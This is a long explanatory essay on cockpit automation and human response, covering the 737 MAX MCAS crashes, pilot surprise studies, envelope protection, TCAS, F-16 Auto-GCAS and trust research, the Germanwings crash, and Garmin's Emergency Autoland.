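This happened on three flights. On a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees too high. The crew countered the nose-down movements several times, then cut electrical power to the stabilizer. When they restored power, the problem returned, so they cut it again and flew to their destination, adjusting the stabilizer with a hand-turned wheel.

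The next day, 29 October, a different crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few of these pushes, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. All 189 people aboard died.

Afterwards, the FAA ordered airlines to add details of the fault to the flight manual and tell pilots to cut power to the stabilizer motor and leave it off. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew had the same kind of failure, with the left sensor reading 59 degrees higher than the right. They discussed the cut-off switches and, according to the flight data, used them. But MCAS had already moved the stabilizer so far that they had to keep pulling hard on the column. About 32 seconds before the crash, the power appears to have been on again. The pilots made two brief corrections, MCAS acted five seconds later,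 and the aircraft dived. All 157 people aboard died, although the crew appear to have identified the right switches.

### What Boeing assumed about the response

Boeing classified unintended operation of MCAS as a "major" failure condition, meaning one that could reduce control or add to the crew's workload but would not normally be catastrophic. This classification relied on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily recognise the nose-down movement, counter it with the normal controls without exceptional skill, and act immediately to relieve the force on the column. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer.

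These assumptions were consistent with the FAA's guidance. The NTSB's report describes the assumed response only as "immediate". A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that the guidance meant a response time of about four seconds. It also found that in 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

The classification mattered because the FAA's ban on single failures covers only catastrophic conditions, so a major one can depend on a single sensor. FAA guidance also accepts a major condition about once in 100,000 flight hours. If MCAS failed that often, and the aircraft crashed whenever the pilots failed to control it, pilots could fail no more than once in 10,000 cases without exceeding the one-in-a-billion limit for crashes. On the three flights the NTSB described, two crews failed. If the true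 rate were one in 10,000, the chance of that would be about one in 33 million. Even if other crews had dealt with the same fault without reporting it, the assumption that pilots would fail so rarely would still have been badly wrong.

Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabilizer, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor, which would also have shaken the captain's control column and set off warnings that the speeds and altitudes disagreed. On the accident flights, the pilots had to identify the stabilizer problem amid all of these alerts. The NTSB found that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of several alerts at once. In a statement issued with the report, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed".

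The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reconsider every case on the MAX where it had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, taking all the possible alerts into account, and change the design, procedures or training where needed. Other manufacturers were to do the same for every US-certified transport aircraft, and the FAA was to alert foreign regulators. The NTSB also called for tested methods of checking assumptions about pilots, and for certification rules that require them. The last two recommendations concerned tools to show crews which action comes first when many alerts sound together. A joint FAA and industry study had already reported in 2002 that there were no good methods for estimating human error in a new design.

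Air France 447 had exposed the same weakness. The aviation authorities had also classified a loss of speed information as "major", expecting pilots to steady the aircraft, diagnose the fault and apply the procedure. The BEA concluded that the accident did not bear out these expectations. It added that a crew who cannot steady the aircraft also lose the chance to diagnose the fault, so one moment of confusion can prevent both. An analysis that treats the two steps as independent therefore overestimates the aircraft's safety.

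Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stay inactive if they disagree by too much. It now acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too far, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after grounding it for 20 months.

### Experiments on surprise

Airlines train pilots for emergencies in simulators, but the pilots often know what is coming. Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested how much this matters with 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release on their 2013 study, reports that all 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented as they are in training. When the same emergencies came up in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or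 made critical errors.

The emergencies were a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on takeoff, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*. When an event surprised them, the pilots responded more slowly and carried out the procedures less accurately. The design isolates the effect of surprise well, because the same pilots had already shown that they knew the procedures. Casner and colleagues concluded that airlines should vary the drills and sometimes run them without notice.

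Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance*, tested twenty airline pilots on recovering from a stall. After practising with predictable exercises, each pilot performed one recovery when expecting the stall and one when surprised by it. They had significantly more difficulty following the recovery procedure they had learned when they were surprised.

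Pilots may not follow a stall recovery procedure even when they have been briefed on it just beforehand. In one scenario in *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, a simulator study published by the FAA, less than a quarter of airline pilots strictly followed the procedure, and less than half kept pushing the nose down until the warning stopped. These results make the mistakes on Air France 447 look less unusual, though most of the pilots in the study would probably have recovered in the end.

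Researchers distinguish startle, the jolt of fear and stress that follows a sudden threat, from surprise, the effort to make sense of something unexpected. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effects of each in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew eight scenarios alone in a moving simulator of a light twin-engined aircraft. Six scenarios included an unexpected event, such as an engine failure, a lightning strike or a false stall warning, and two were normal flights. While flying, the pilots listened to a series of numbers and pressed a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. Their response times showed how much attention they had to spare.

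After each flight, pilots rated their startle and surprise on scales from 1 to 5. Each extra point of startle slowed their responses to the numbers by 49 milliseconds. Surprise had no significant effect once the researchers adjusted for startle and for differences between the scenarios. More experienced pilots slowed down less.

Going from the bottom of the startle scale to the top would add only about 0.2 seconds to each response. The engine failure slowed pilots by 0.26 seconds compared with a normal takeoff, even after the researchers allowed for startle and surprise. It also reduced the share of correct answers by about 25 percentage points. The pilots had to fly by hand to correct for the dead engine, which probably took more of their attention than the shock did. The false stall warning needed no correction but had a similar effect to the emergencies that did, possibly because the noise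 continued.

These pilots knew they were in no danger and had no second pilot to help or distract them, so the study can't show how large the effect would be in a real emergency. The result for surprise is also uncertain, because the scenarios may have been too easy to explain. The crew of Air France 447 faced a situation that was much harder to explain, and they never worked it out. Landman, Groen and colleagues argue in *Keep Calm and Reframe*, a summary of their research written for pilots, that stress can severely impair a person's ability to revise their understanding of a situation, and that even a minor surprise can lead pilots to act on reflex instead of analysis.

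Training may help with this. In an experiment that EASA published, line pilots who learned a technique for managing startle in a short course were better at collecting information after an unexpected event. But that experiment was also in a simulator, where the pilots may have been expecting trouble, like Newton and colleagues' crews on their later approaches.

### Other ways to hand back control

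Designers could make the system warn the crew earlier, but this helps only when a problem develops slowly. The Colgan aircraft lost speed gradually, so an alert before the stall warning would have given the pilots time to add power. On Air France 447, the speed readings became wrong about a second before the autopilot disconnected, so only the weather could have given the crew useful notice. Earlier incidents had shown that ice crystals could block the probes, but the BEA found that crews still did not treat the blockage as a risk in cruise.

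A clearer warning would have been more useful than an earlier one. The BEA recommended that EASA consider a dedicated message for when the computers detect inconsistent speeds. The NTSB notes that the recommendation was closed in February 2019, with the response rated only "partially adequate". A message naming the fault would have pointed the crew to the procedure, although it would have competed with the other alarms.

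An autopilot could also hand back control gradually, one part of the task at a time, so that the pilot steers while the automation holds the altitude. SAFEdeck instead normally waits until a pilot has taken control. The A330 already did something close to a gradual handover. In alternate 2 law, the aircraft stays nearly level if nobody moves the stick forward or back, unless the turbulence is severe. The pilot flying needed only small sideways corrections to keep the wings level. Partial help is of little use if the pilot doesn't know it is there, and he pulled the nose up while correcting the roll.

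A third possibility is to keep the autopilot engaged in a simpler form. On Air France 447, the speed data failed but the attitude sensors were working. An autopilot could have kept the wings level, held the nose at its existing angle and set the thrust for level flight, which is essentially what the pilots were supposed to do under the procedure. The pilot flying's speed display was wrong for 61 seconds at most. The early British automatic landing system did much the same once it stopped following the glideslope.

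The risk is that the autopilot will act on bad data. An autopilot that treated the false drop to 60 knots as real might have pushed the nose down sharply. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false sensor data before both 737 MAX crashes. The automation would have to use only data it can check against another source. The Boeing 787 can calculate a backup speed from the angle of attack when its ordinary speeds disagree, but this relies on angle-of-attack sensors, the type that failed on the MAX.

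An autopilot that carried on could also conceal the fault, as Bainbridge feared. The crew would need to know that it was no longer controlling speed and that they should soon take over or find the cause. The simplified autopilot would add another mode for them to notice while they were already dealing with alarms.

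## Systems that can overrule the pilot or act without being asked

An ordinary autopilot flies when a pilot engages it and stops when a pilot takes over. Other systems run in the background and act when a computer calculates that the aircraft is about to stall or to hit another aircraft or the ground. MCAS, the software involved in both 737 MAX crashes, was one of these. Such systems act at some of the critical moments that are commonly said to be left to people.

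### Hard limits and soft limits

The flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. Envelope protection is software that resists or blocks commands that would take the aircraft outside that range. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has hard limits. In normal law, the default control mode, pilots can't exceed them however far they move the stick. The Boeing 777, Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, entered service in 1995 with soft limits. Its controls become heavier near the edge of the envelope, but a pilot who uses enough force can go past it.

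| | Airbus A320 in normal law | Boeing 777 in its normal mode |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | No more than 67 degrees. If the pilot lets go of the stick beyond 33 degrees, the aircraft rolls back to 33. | Beyond about 35 degrees the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can overpower it. |
| Stall | The angle of attack stops short of the stall, even with the stick fully back. | The control column shakes and becomes much harder to pull, but the pilot can keep pulling. |
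| Load | No more than 2.5 g with the flaps retracted. | The column gets heavier as the load rises, with no fixed limit. |
| Overspeed | The nose rises by itself, and the stick has less power to lower it. | Holding the nose down takes more and more force. |

A load of 1 g is the aircraft's normal weight. In a level turn the wings have to hold the aircraft up and also pull it round, so the load is 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle. At the A320's bank limit, that gives:

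1 ÷ cos 67° ≈ 2.56 g

The limits on bank and load are therefore nearly equivalent. Certification rules require an airliner's structure to bear 2.5 g without lasting damage and 3.75 g, one and a half times as much, for three seconds without breaking. A hard limit prevents the pilot from using the range between those figures.

Airbus argues that hard limits let pilots use the aircraft's full safe performance. A crew about to hit a mountain can pull the stick all the way back at once, whereas on a conventional aircraft they have to judge how far they can pull without stalling. In 2009 a US Airways A320 lost thrust in both engines after hitting geese, and its captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed it on the Hudson River. The NTSB found that the protections let him pull the stick fully back without any risk of stalling, but that the same software reduced the nose-up movement he commanded just before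 the aircraft hit the water.

Boeing holds that the pilot should have final authority, because designers can't foresee every emergency. Supporters of this view often cite the China Airlines 747 that rolled over off San Francisco in 1985 and fell about 30,000 feet. Its crew pulled out at around 5 g, twice the design load of 2.5 g. Parts of the tail tore off, but everyone aboard survived. A pull-out at 2.5 g would have taken well over twice the height. Airbus's supporters reply that an aircraft with limits the pilot can't override would probably not have rolled over.

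The strongest evidence for some kind of protection comes from accidents in which pilots lost control of sound aircraft. In 2007 a Kenya Airways 737 took off at night from Douala, Cameroon. The captain called for the autopilot, but it did not engage, and for almost a minute neither pilot noticed the aircraft slowly rolling to the right. The captain's corrections then made the roll worse, and all 114 people aboard died. An A320 or a 777 would have resisted that roll.

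Airbus's annual accident analysis puts the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents about 90% lower for the newest generation of jets, which have envelope protection, than for the generation before. But newer jets also have other improvements, and a different mix of airlines flies them. Airbus also counts the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits, in the newest generation, so its figure can't show whether hard limits are better than soft ones. Boeing's annual summaries give similar rates, about one fatal crash in ten million departures, for the A320 family and the 737 Next Generation, which has conventional controls and no comparable limits. Comparing the 777 with Airbus's A330 would be fairer, but both types have had too few accidents for the comparison to mean much. The A330's best-known accident, Air France 447, also happened after the plane had lost its envelope protection.

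Hard limits can do harm when the sensors are wrong. In 2008 a Qantas A330 off Western Australia pitched down sharply twice because one of its three air data units was sending false spikes in the angle-of-attack data. The captain pulled back and at first got no response, and more than 100 people were injured. In 2014 two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in the climb, and the flight computers rejected the correct reading from the third. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet, and the crew had to keep pulling on the stick to hold it level until they switched off part of the air data system, which put the aircraft into alternate law and removed the protection. Airbus crews can therefore get past the hard limits only if they know which switches to use. A 777 pilot can pull harder, but this helps only if the pilot recognises that the computer is wrong.

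### A command from the other aircraft

Airborne collision avoidance takes a decision away from the controller on the ground as well as the pilot. The airliner version, TCAS, sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft. It calculates each aircraft's distance from the delay before the reply, and the reply contains the aircraft's height. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time left before the aircraft would meet. Two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each close at 463 metres per second, so they are 16 kilometres apart 35 seconds before they would meet.

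The system first alerts the crew to the traffic. If the danger persists, it issues a command, usually to climb or descend, about 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. The two aircraft exchange data so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The designers assumed that pilots would respond within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. With 25 seconds of warning, and allowing for the time needed to reach that speed, each aircraft would climb or descend about 460 feet, and they would pass roughly 920 feet apart. An aircraft whose pilot took ten seconds to respond would climb or descend only about 335 feet.

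On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people, most of them children, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss controller responsible was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled part of the system that warned of conflicts. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend.

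The Tupolev's first officer pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, but the controller repeated the instruction to descend and the crew kept descending. The 757's crew followed TCAS and descended too. The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people on board. German investigators found that the rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Russian airline's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional aid, so the crew had some reason to follow the controller. A Japan Airlines crew had also followed the controller instead of TCAS the year before. They avoided hitting another of the airline's jets only by a violent manoeuvre that injured about 100 people.

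In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, stated explicitly that pilots must follow the TCAS command even if a controller says the opposite. One reason is that TCAS coordinates the commands it gives the two aircraft, so a pilot who does something else, however sensible it looks from one cockpit, may move into the path of the aircraft that is obeying. Manufacturers also changed the software so that it more readily reverses a command when the other aircraft isn't complying.

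Pilots still did not always comply. In 2007 James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported how pilots near Boston had responded to commands to climb. Only 13% responded as quickly and strongly as the designers had assumed. Another 63% went the right way but too slowly or gently, and 24% went the wrong way. Some of those pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and judged that it posed no danger, and many commands concern aircraft that would have missed anyway. But a pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, and the Überlingen controller had given the Tupolev's crew the wrong direction for the other aircraft.

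Pilots used to have to disconnect the autopilot and fly the commanded climb or descent by hand. Airbus offered an alternative, certified on the A380 in 2009, and has since extended it to other types. The autopilot stays engaged and flies the manoeuvre while the pilots watch, and they can disconnect it. Airbus reasoned that surprised pilots tended to react late or too sharply, and occasionally in the wrong direction. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this moves the system from level 4 towards level 6, where the computer acts unless the pilot stops it.

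### Pulling a fighter out of a dive

In a sharp turn, a fighter pilot can pass out as blood drains from the brain. In cloud or at night, the inner ear can give a pilot a false sense of which way is up. Either can cause a working aircraft to fly into the ground. Such crashes account for about 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL).

Terrain warnings made airliners much safer, but a Defense Department review in 2005 and 2006 found that they had not changed the rate at which fighters crashed into the ground. Niedober, Ho and colleagues give several reasons in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*. A pilot who is unconscious or disoriented can't respond to a warning. Other pilots fail to recognise the warning or make the wrong manoeuvre, and pilots had switched some systems off because of false alarms.

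The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) flies the recovery itself. Work on it began in 1984 with a version that used a radar altimeter to judge how close the ground was. In the early 1990s engineers switched to a digital terrain map. The US Air Force began fitting the system to operational F-16s in 2014.

The system uses the aircraft's navigation equipment to locate it on the map and projects its flight path over the terrain. It continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it recovered now. When that path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g, and gives control back to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

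The hard part was choosing when the system should take over. A system that acts early is safer, but it interrupts pilots who are flying low on purpose. In flight tests, pilots dived at terrain, pulled up when they felt they had to, and then rated their anxiety, so that researchers could tell whether they had pulled up later or earlier than they meant to. The tests showed that pilots judged their safety margin by time, whereas earlier designs had measured it as a height above the ground. A recovery did not bother pilots if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Engineers called this interval the nuisance budget, and all the errors in the map, sensors and predictions had to fit inside it.

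Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees and 500 knots. It is losing about 180 metres of height every second, and would lose about 490 metres more during a 5 g pull-up before levelling off. The system would therefore act between 770 and 490 metres above the ground, ignoring the time needed to roll. Even at 770 metres, the aircraft is little more than four seconds from impact, and almost any pilot who was going to pull up would already have done so.

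Auto-GCAS leaves the pilot in control while the pilot could still act, and takes over only when nearly all of that time has gone. This is how it avoids Bainbridge's objection to splitting a critical decision between a person and a machine. The engineers' ranked principles are similarly cautious. According to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015), the system must first do no harm, then not impede the pilot, and only then avoid a collision. Pilots can also switch it off, and they can override a recovery, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by one of the system's developers.

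According to Air Combat Command, which is responsible for much of the US fighter force, the Air Force approved the software because of work by a researcher named Mapes, who calculated that every dollar spent on the system would preserve $65 worth of aircraft.

The F/A-18 Hornet's version differs in that it gives visible and audible warnings first, and levels the wings and pulls up only if the pilot does not respond (Briggs, 2026, *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*). It can't add power, because the older Hornets have manual throttles. Sixteen of the test flights, over desert and mountains, were only to check for false activations. A major who helped test the system cautioned that it "doesn't replace disciplined flight planning and conduct".

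### How many it has saved

Lockheed Martin credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s when it announced a contract to install it on Israeli F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. One of the pilots was a student who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. The aircraft had begun to roll upright by the time the student woke up and pulled harder.

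Other counts are higher because they include the F-22. Cremedas (2022) reported in *Software Saves Lives* that the Air Force Safety Center counted 15 people saved, including the pilots in three F-22 incidents between 2016 and 2021. Lockheed Martin regarded only one of the three as a definite save. Counting a save always requires a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. Some of these pilots might have recovered by themselves, but probably not many, given how late the system acts.

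F-16s without the system still crash. In January 2026 a Taiwanese pilot disappeared over the sea in an F-16V after reporting a software anomaly and flying in a way that suggested disorientation. Taiwan's defence minister then promised that the 139 F-16Vs without the system would have it by the following year (Chin, 2026, *All F-16s to get ground collision avoidance systems*). The US Navy told Congress that the technology could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025).

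### Whether pilots trust it

Auto-GCAS is useful for studying trust because the risks are real and pilots can turn it off. Before it entered service, researchers from California State University, NASA and the Air Force studied the people who had built and tested it. For *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots, watched test missions, and joined the pilots at conferences and meals.

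The test pilots cared most about false alarms. They said the system never pulled up sooner than they would have themselves, which reassured them that it wouldn't interfere with a mission. Lyons and colleagues, reporting on the same group, add that the pilots liked the recovery because they had learned it in training. They also liked the chevrons, two arrow-shaped marks on the head-up display that move together as the aircraft nears the point where the system will act.

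Pilots told Koltai and colleagues that they had trusted Auto-GCAS before flying it because they respected the engineers, and that they would more readily trust a new system if a fellow pilot presented it. They expected older pilots to be the slowest to accept Auto-GCAS. Some people in the Air Force also believed that crashes into the ground "weed out the weak", so good pilots didn't need the system. Its backers responded by promoting it as an aid to combat as well as safety.

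Niedober and colleagues put similar questions to 15 engineers, using Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation. Level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and always tells the human, was the highest level that 80% of the engineers and 65% of the test pilots said they would be comfortable with. When the engineers guessed what pilots would say, level 7 was again the most common answer, chosen by 46%, so as a group they predicted the pilots' preference correctly.

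These people had a stake in the system, and many had worked on it for years. Their approval shows that experts who understood Auto-GCAS in detail were willing to rely on it, but not how an ordinary squadron pilot would react. The test pilots' views on age and on other countries' pilots were only opinions.

The Air Force therefore followed pilots in operational squadrons. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes a four-year study with visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the conclusion after the first year, based on interviews, that F-16 pilots generally welcomed the system and trusted it appropriately. Pilots began with what the researchers call healthy scepticism and became more trusting as the system worked and saved lives.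 When it malfunctioned, they tended to blame the hardware.

Slides from the study, published by the National Academies, give a less favorable summary. In the first year the team surveyed 142 pilots and interviewed 168, and trust was "highly variable" and "moderate at best". Both accounts can be right, since moderate trust may be appropriate for a system that few pilots have seen in action, and the slides put the activation rate at only about 10%. But to show that trust is calibrated, researchers would have to compare it with what the system can do in particular situations, and interviews are a weak way to do that.

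Two papers each analyse a survey of 142 F-16 pilots, which suggests that both used the first-year survey. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*, linked trust to the pilots themselves, to what they had learned about the system and to the situation. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) tested a standard model of why people adopt technology. Pilots who found the system useful were much more likely to use it, which for Auto-GCAS only means not switching it off. Ease of use mattered less and had a medium-sized link to how useful pilots found the system. A survey taken at one time can't show whether pilots found the system useful before or after they began using it, since those who leave it on have more chance to see its value.

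Overtrust would be more dangerous. Lyons and colleagues warned in their study of test pilots that the chevrons, which show how much room is left, might encourage people to fly closer to the ground. Ho and colleagues then found in the squadrons that the chevrons could change how pilots fly. The designers had assumed that pilots would fly as before.

A rough calculation suggests that this would reduce the benefit but not cancel it. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past. If the system achieved that, pilots would have to get into such trouble fifty times as often to cancel the benefit. However, the 98% might not hold if pilots flew differently and got into trouble that the designers had not studied.

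Mark Ruddell, an engineer at the Air Force Safety Center, told Cremedas that pilots had gone from disliking the idea of a computer flying their aircraft to asking when they would get the system. They became more willing to rely on it after the Air Force had taken a critical decision away from them, the opposite of what the common account would predict. But they could still switch it off, and the engineers had worked hard to make sure they would rarely want to.

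Systems that automatically avoid other aircraft have made less progress. AFRL and its partners developed a version that prevents collisions with other aircraft as well as with the ground, and flight-tested it successfully in 2017. It relies on aircraft sharing their positions, and AFRL said the Air Force lacked a secure data link fast enough to do this.

### When the pilot is the danger

Auto-GCAS is designed for pilots who want to avoid a crash, but a pilot may intend to cause one. On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit, and the first officer, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door. Lubitz changed the autopilot's selected altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The autopilot descended as instructed, and about ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. The BEA concluded that Lubitz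 crashed the aircraft deliberately.

Envelope protection did not act because the aircraft stayed inside its envelope throughout the descent. The terrain warning sounded, but the system could not take control of the aircraft. Designers had left the altitude setting to pilots as a safeguard against the automation descending too far, but Lubitz used it to fly the aircraft into the ground. The captain could not get back into the cockpit because of its reinforced door, which airlines had fitted after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to stop attackers. Sixteen months earlier, the captain of a LAM Mozambique Airlines flight had locked out the first officer and crashed the aircraft in much the same way, killing 33 people.

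In 2006 Boeing patented an "uninterruptible" autopilot intended to defeat hijackers. A pilot, a sensor on the cockpit door or a signal from the ground could switch it on. It would then fly the aircraft to a landing, and nobody aboard could switch it off. After the Germanwings crash, the head of Germany's air traffic control service, Klaus-Dieter Scheurle, suggested that controllers should be able to take over an airliner remotely in an emergency. German pilots' representatives objected that hackers could exploit such a link.

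False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose airlines make 40 million flights a year and a pilot deliberately crashes one of them every five years, or one flight in 200 million. A lockout system that activated wrongly on one flight in ten million would do so 20 times for each real attempt. If more than one in 20 of those mistaken lockouts ended in a crash, the system would cause more crashes than it prevented. It would also have to distinguish a crime from an unusual emergency. Sullenberger's A320 was descending over a city towards a river, with no runway ahead, and a system that took control could not have kept it flying because neither engine was working.

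A more modest design would pull an airliner up before it hit the ground, as Auto-GCAS does with a fighter, but would not let the pilot cancel the recovery. That might have kept the Germanwings aircraft above the mountains for a time. But a pilot alone in the cockpit could still shut down the engines, and the software would have to distinguish landings from other descents. A faulty terrain map or position could then stop a good crew from landing. The override in Auto-GCAS makes the system acceptable to pilots and protects them from its errors, and no one has found a way to keep that protection while denying the override to a pilot like Lubitz. Garmin's Emergency Autoland, for smaller aircraft, also lets a pilot who has recovered take back control.

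Regulators relied on people instead. Within days of the crash, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two crew members in the cockpit at all times, with a flight attendant stepping in when a pilot left. In 2016 it let airlines decide after assessing the risks, and German airlines dropped the rule the following year. Critics had pointed out that the rule meant opening the door more often and admitting more people to the cockpit. The BEA's recommendations focused on pilots' mental health, including when doctors should break confidentiality and how to protect the income of pilots who lost their licence. Extended minimum-crew operations would make the problem harder, because one pilot would be alone at the controls for two hours or more on every such flight.

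## Emergency Autoland and the crew that chose to rely on it

Garmin, an American maker of cockpit displays and navigation equipment, designed Emergency Autoland for when no pilot is able to fly the aircraft. The system chooses an airport, flies there, lands and stops on the runway. It is mainly for small aircraft with a single pilot, whose passengers would otherwise have little chance of landing safely if that pilot collapsed.

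The idea for Emergency Autoland came from a 1999 accident in which a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure and its pilots stopped answering controllers. The jet flew on for nearly four hours before crashing in South Dakota, killing all six people aboard. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the accident haunted Phil Straub, then a software engineer at Garmin and now head of its aviation division. By about 2011 Garmin had a capable digital autopilot, navigation software and a synthetic voice, and it set out to combine them. Garmin made its first fully automatic landing in early 2016, and the FAA certified the system in 2020 on the Piper M600, a single-engined turboprop.

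### From activation to engine shutdown

Anyone aboard can start the system by pressing a guarded button. It also starts by itself if the pilot seems inactive. On the King Air, a twin-engined turboprop, a message appears when nobody has touched a Garmin control for 20 minutes, according to King Air Magazine. After another minute the message turns amber and a chime sounds, and 30 seconds later the system takes over. At 270 knots, the aircraft would cover nearly 100 nautical miles in those 21.5 minutes. The delay does little harm in cruise, where the ordinary autopilot holds the path, but the system would start too late to help a pilot who collapsed just before landing. A shorter delay would interrupt healthy pilots who had no reason to touch anything.

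A second trigger is unstable flight. On aircraft with Garmin's stability protection, the controls resist if the pilot banks too steeply or flies too fast or too slowly. According to *Hands off*, a flight report from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), if a pilot keeps fighting this resistance, as a disoriented pilot in cloud might, the autopilot levels the aircraft, and Emergency Autoland begins if the pilot doesn't switch the autopilot off after a while.

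The system can also start after a loss of cabin pressure. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice for pilots and controllers, explains that the autopilot first makes an emergency descent. By default it turns left 90 degrees and descends to 15,000 feet, where there is more oxygen. If nobody has cancelled the descent by then, Emergency Autoland activates.

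Once active, the system sets the transponder to the emergency code and broadcasts a mayday on the frequency the pilot was using and on 121.5 MHz, the emergency frequency. It normally flies straight for 25 seconds, which gives controllers time to move other aircraft, and then turns towards its chosen airport. That airport must be within 200 nautical miles, or within the aircraft's remaining range if that is shorter, and must have a published approach that uses satellite navigation. The system ranks the candidates by runway length, wind, weather, terrain and other factors. It favours airports with a control tower but is unlikely to pick one that handles more than 15 million passengers a year.

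Controllers then hear a synthetic voice announce "pilot incapacitation" and give the aircraft's position, the airport, the runway and the minutes until landing. Passengers see a map, the time remaining and the fuel on board. Franklin (2021) stresses in *Emergency Autoland*, an EASA explainer for pilots, that the person in the front seat must keep hands and feet off the controls, which move by themselves. A passenger can talk to controllers by following prompts on a touchscreen. Straub told The Air Current that Garmin had worried about "frantic passengers", so it designed the screen to keep their hands away from the flight controls and the autopilot disconnect button.

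If the aircraft arrives too high, it descends in a holding pattern. It then lowers the flaps and landing gear and flies the approach by satellite navigation, with a radio altimeter helping to time the flare. After touchdown it brakes along the centreline until it stops, and on most types it shuts down the engines.

### What the system cannot do

Emergency Autoland does not detect other aircraft, and it does not follow controllers' instructions or commands from the collision-avoidance system, TCAS. The UK regulator warns that the other aircraft's TCAS may therefore have to reverse its own command. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* gives the same account. The system may land in the opposite direction to other traffic, and if it loses the satellite signal, it flies straight ahead until the signal returns.

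Early versions of Emergency Autoland did not check official notices of closed runways. Newer ones do, but in 2024 the UK regulator cautioned that not every aircraft had a newer version. The most serious limit is that the system will not abandon a landing and go around for another attempt. It lands even if a vehicle is on the runway, so controllers have to clear the runway and the surrounding airspace.

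### Why the safety case needs an incapacitated pilot

Airliner autoland, which crews use routinely, needs redundant equipment on board and suitable transmitters at the airport. Straub told The Air Current that the full requirements would have put the system out of reach for many small aircraft, which often use small airports. Garmin argued for relaxing some of them because its system was only for emergencies. Straub called the loss of the pilot a "post-catastrophic" event, meaning that the flight would probably crash anyway.

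A rough calculation illustrates this argument. Suppose lone pilots collapse 0.45 times per million flight hours, the upper rate Roelen, Simons and colleagues cited for complete medical incapacitation. If every collapse led to a crash, there would be 450 crashes per billion flight hours. An emergency system that crashed once in every 100 uses would reduce this to 4.5. The same system would be intolerable for everyday landings, because it would crash one flight in 100.

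The FAA and EASA generally accepted Garmin's argument, though they required extensive flight tests and an analysis of how the system could fail. Neither Garmin nor the FAA would tell The Air Current which requirements they had relaxed, so outsiders can't tell how far the system falls short of airliner standards. In 2020 a Garmin spokeswoman told Aerospace America that a version for routine landings would be "much tougher" to certify.

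The calculation also explains the restrictions on use. The King Air's flight manual supplement limits the system to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation and prohibits it in normal operations. Franklin also advised against using it when the pilot is fully able to land. The FAA described the rule a little more loosely to The Air Current, saying that partially incapacitated pilots may activate the system and that pilots may not use it "unless there is an emergency".

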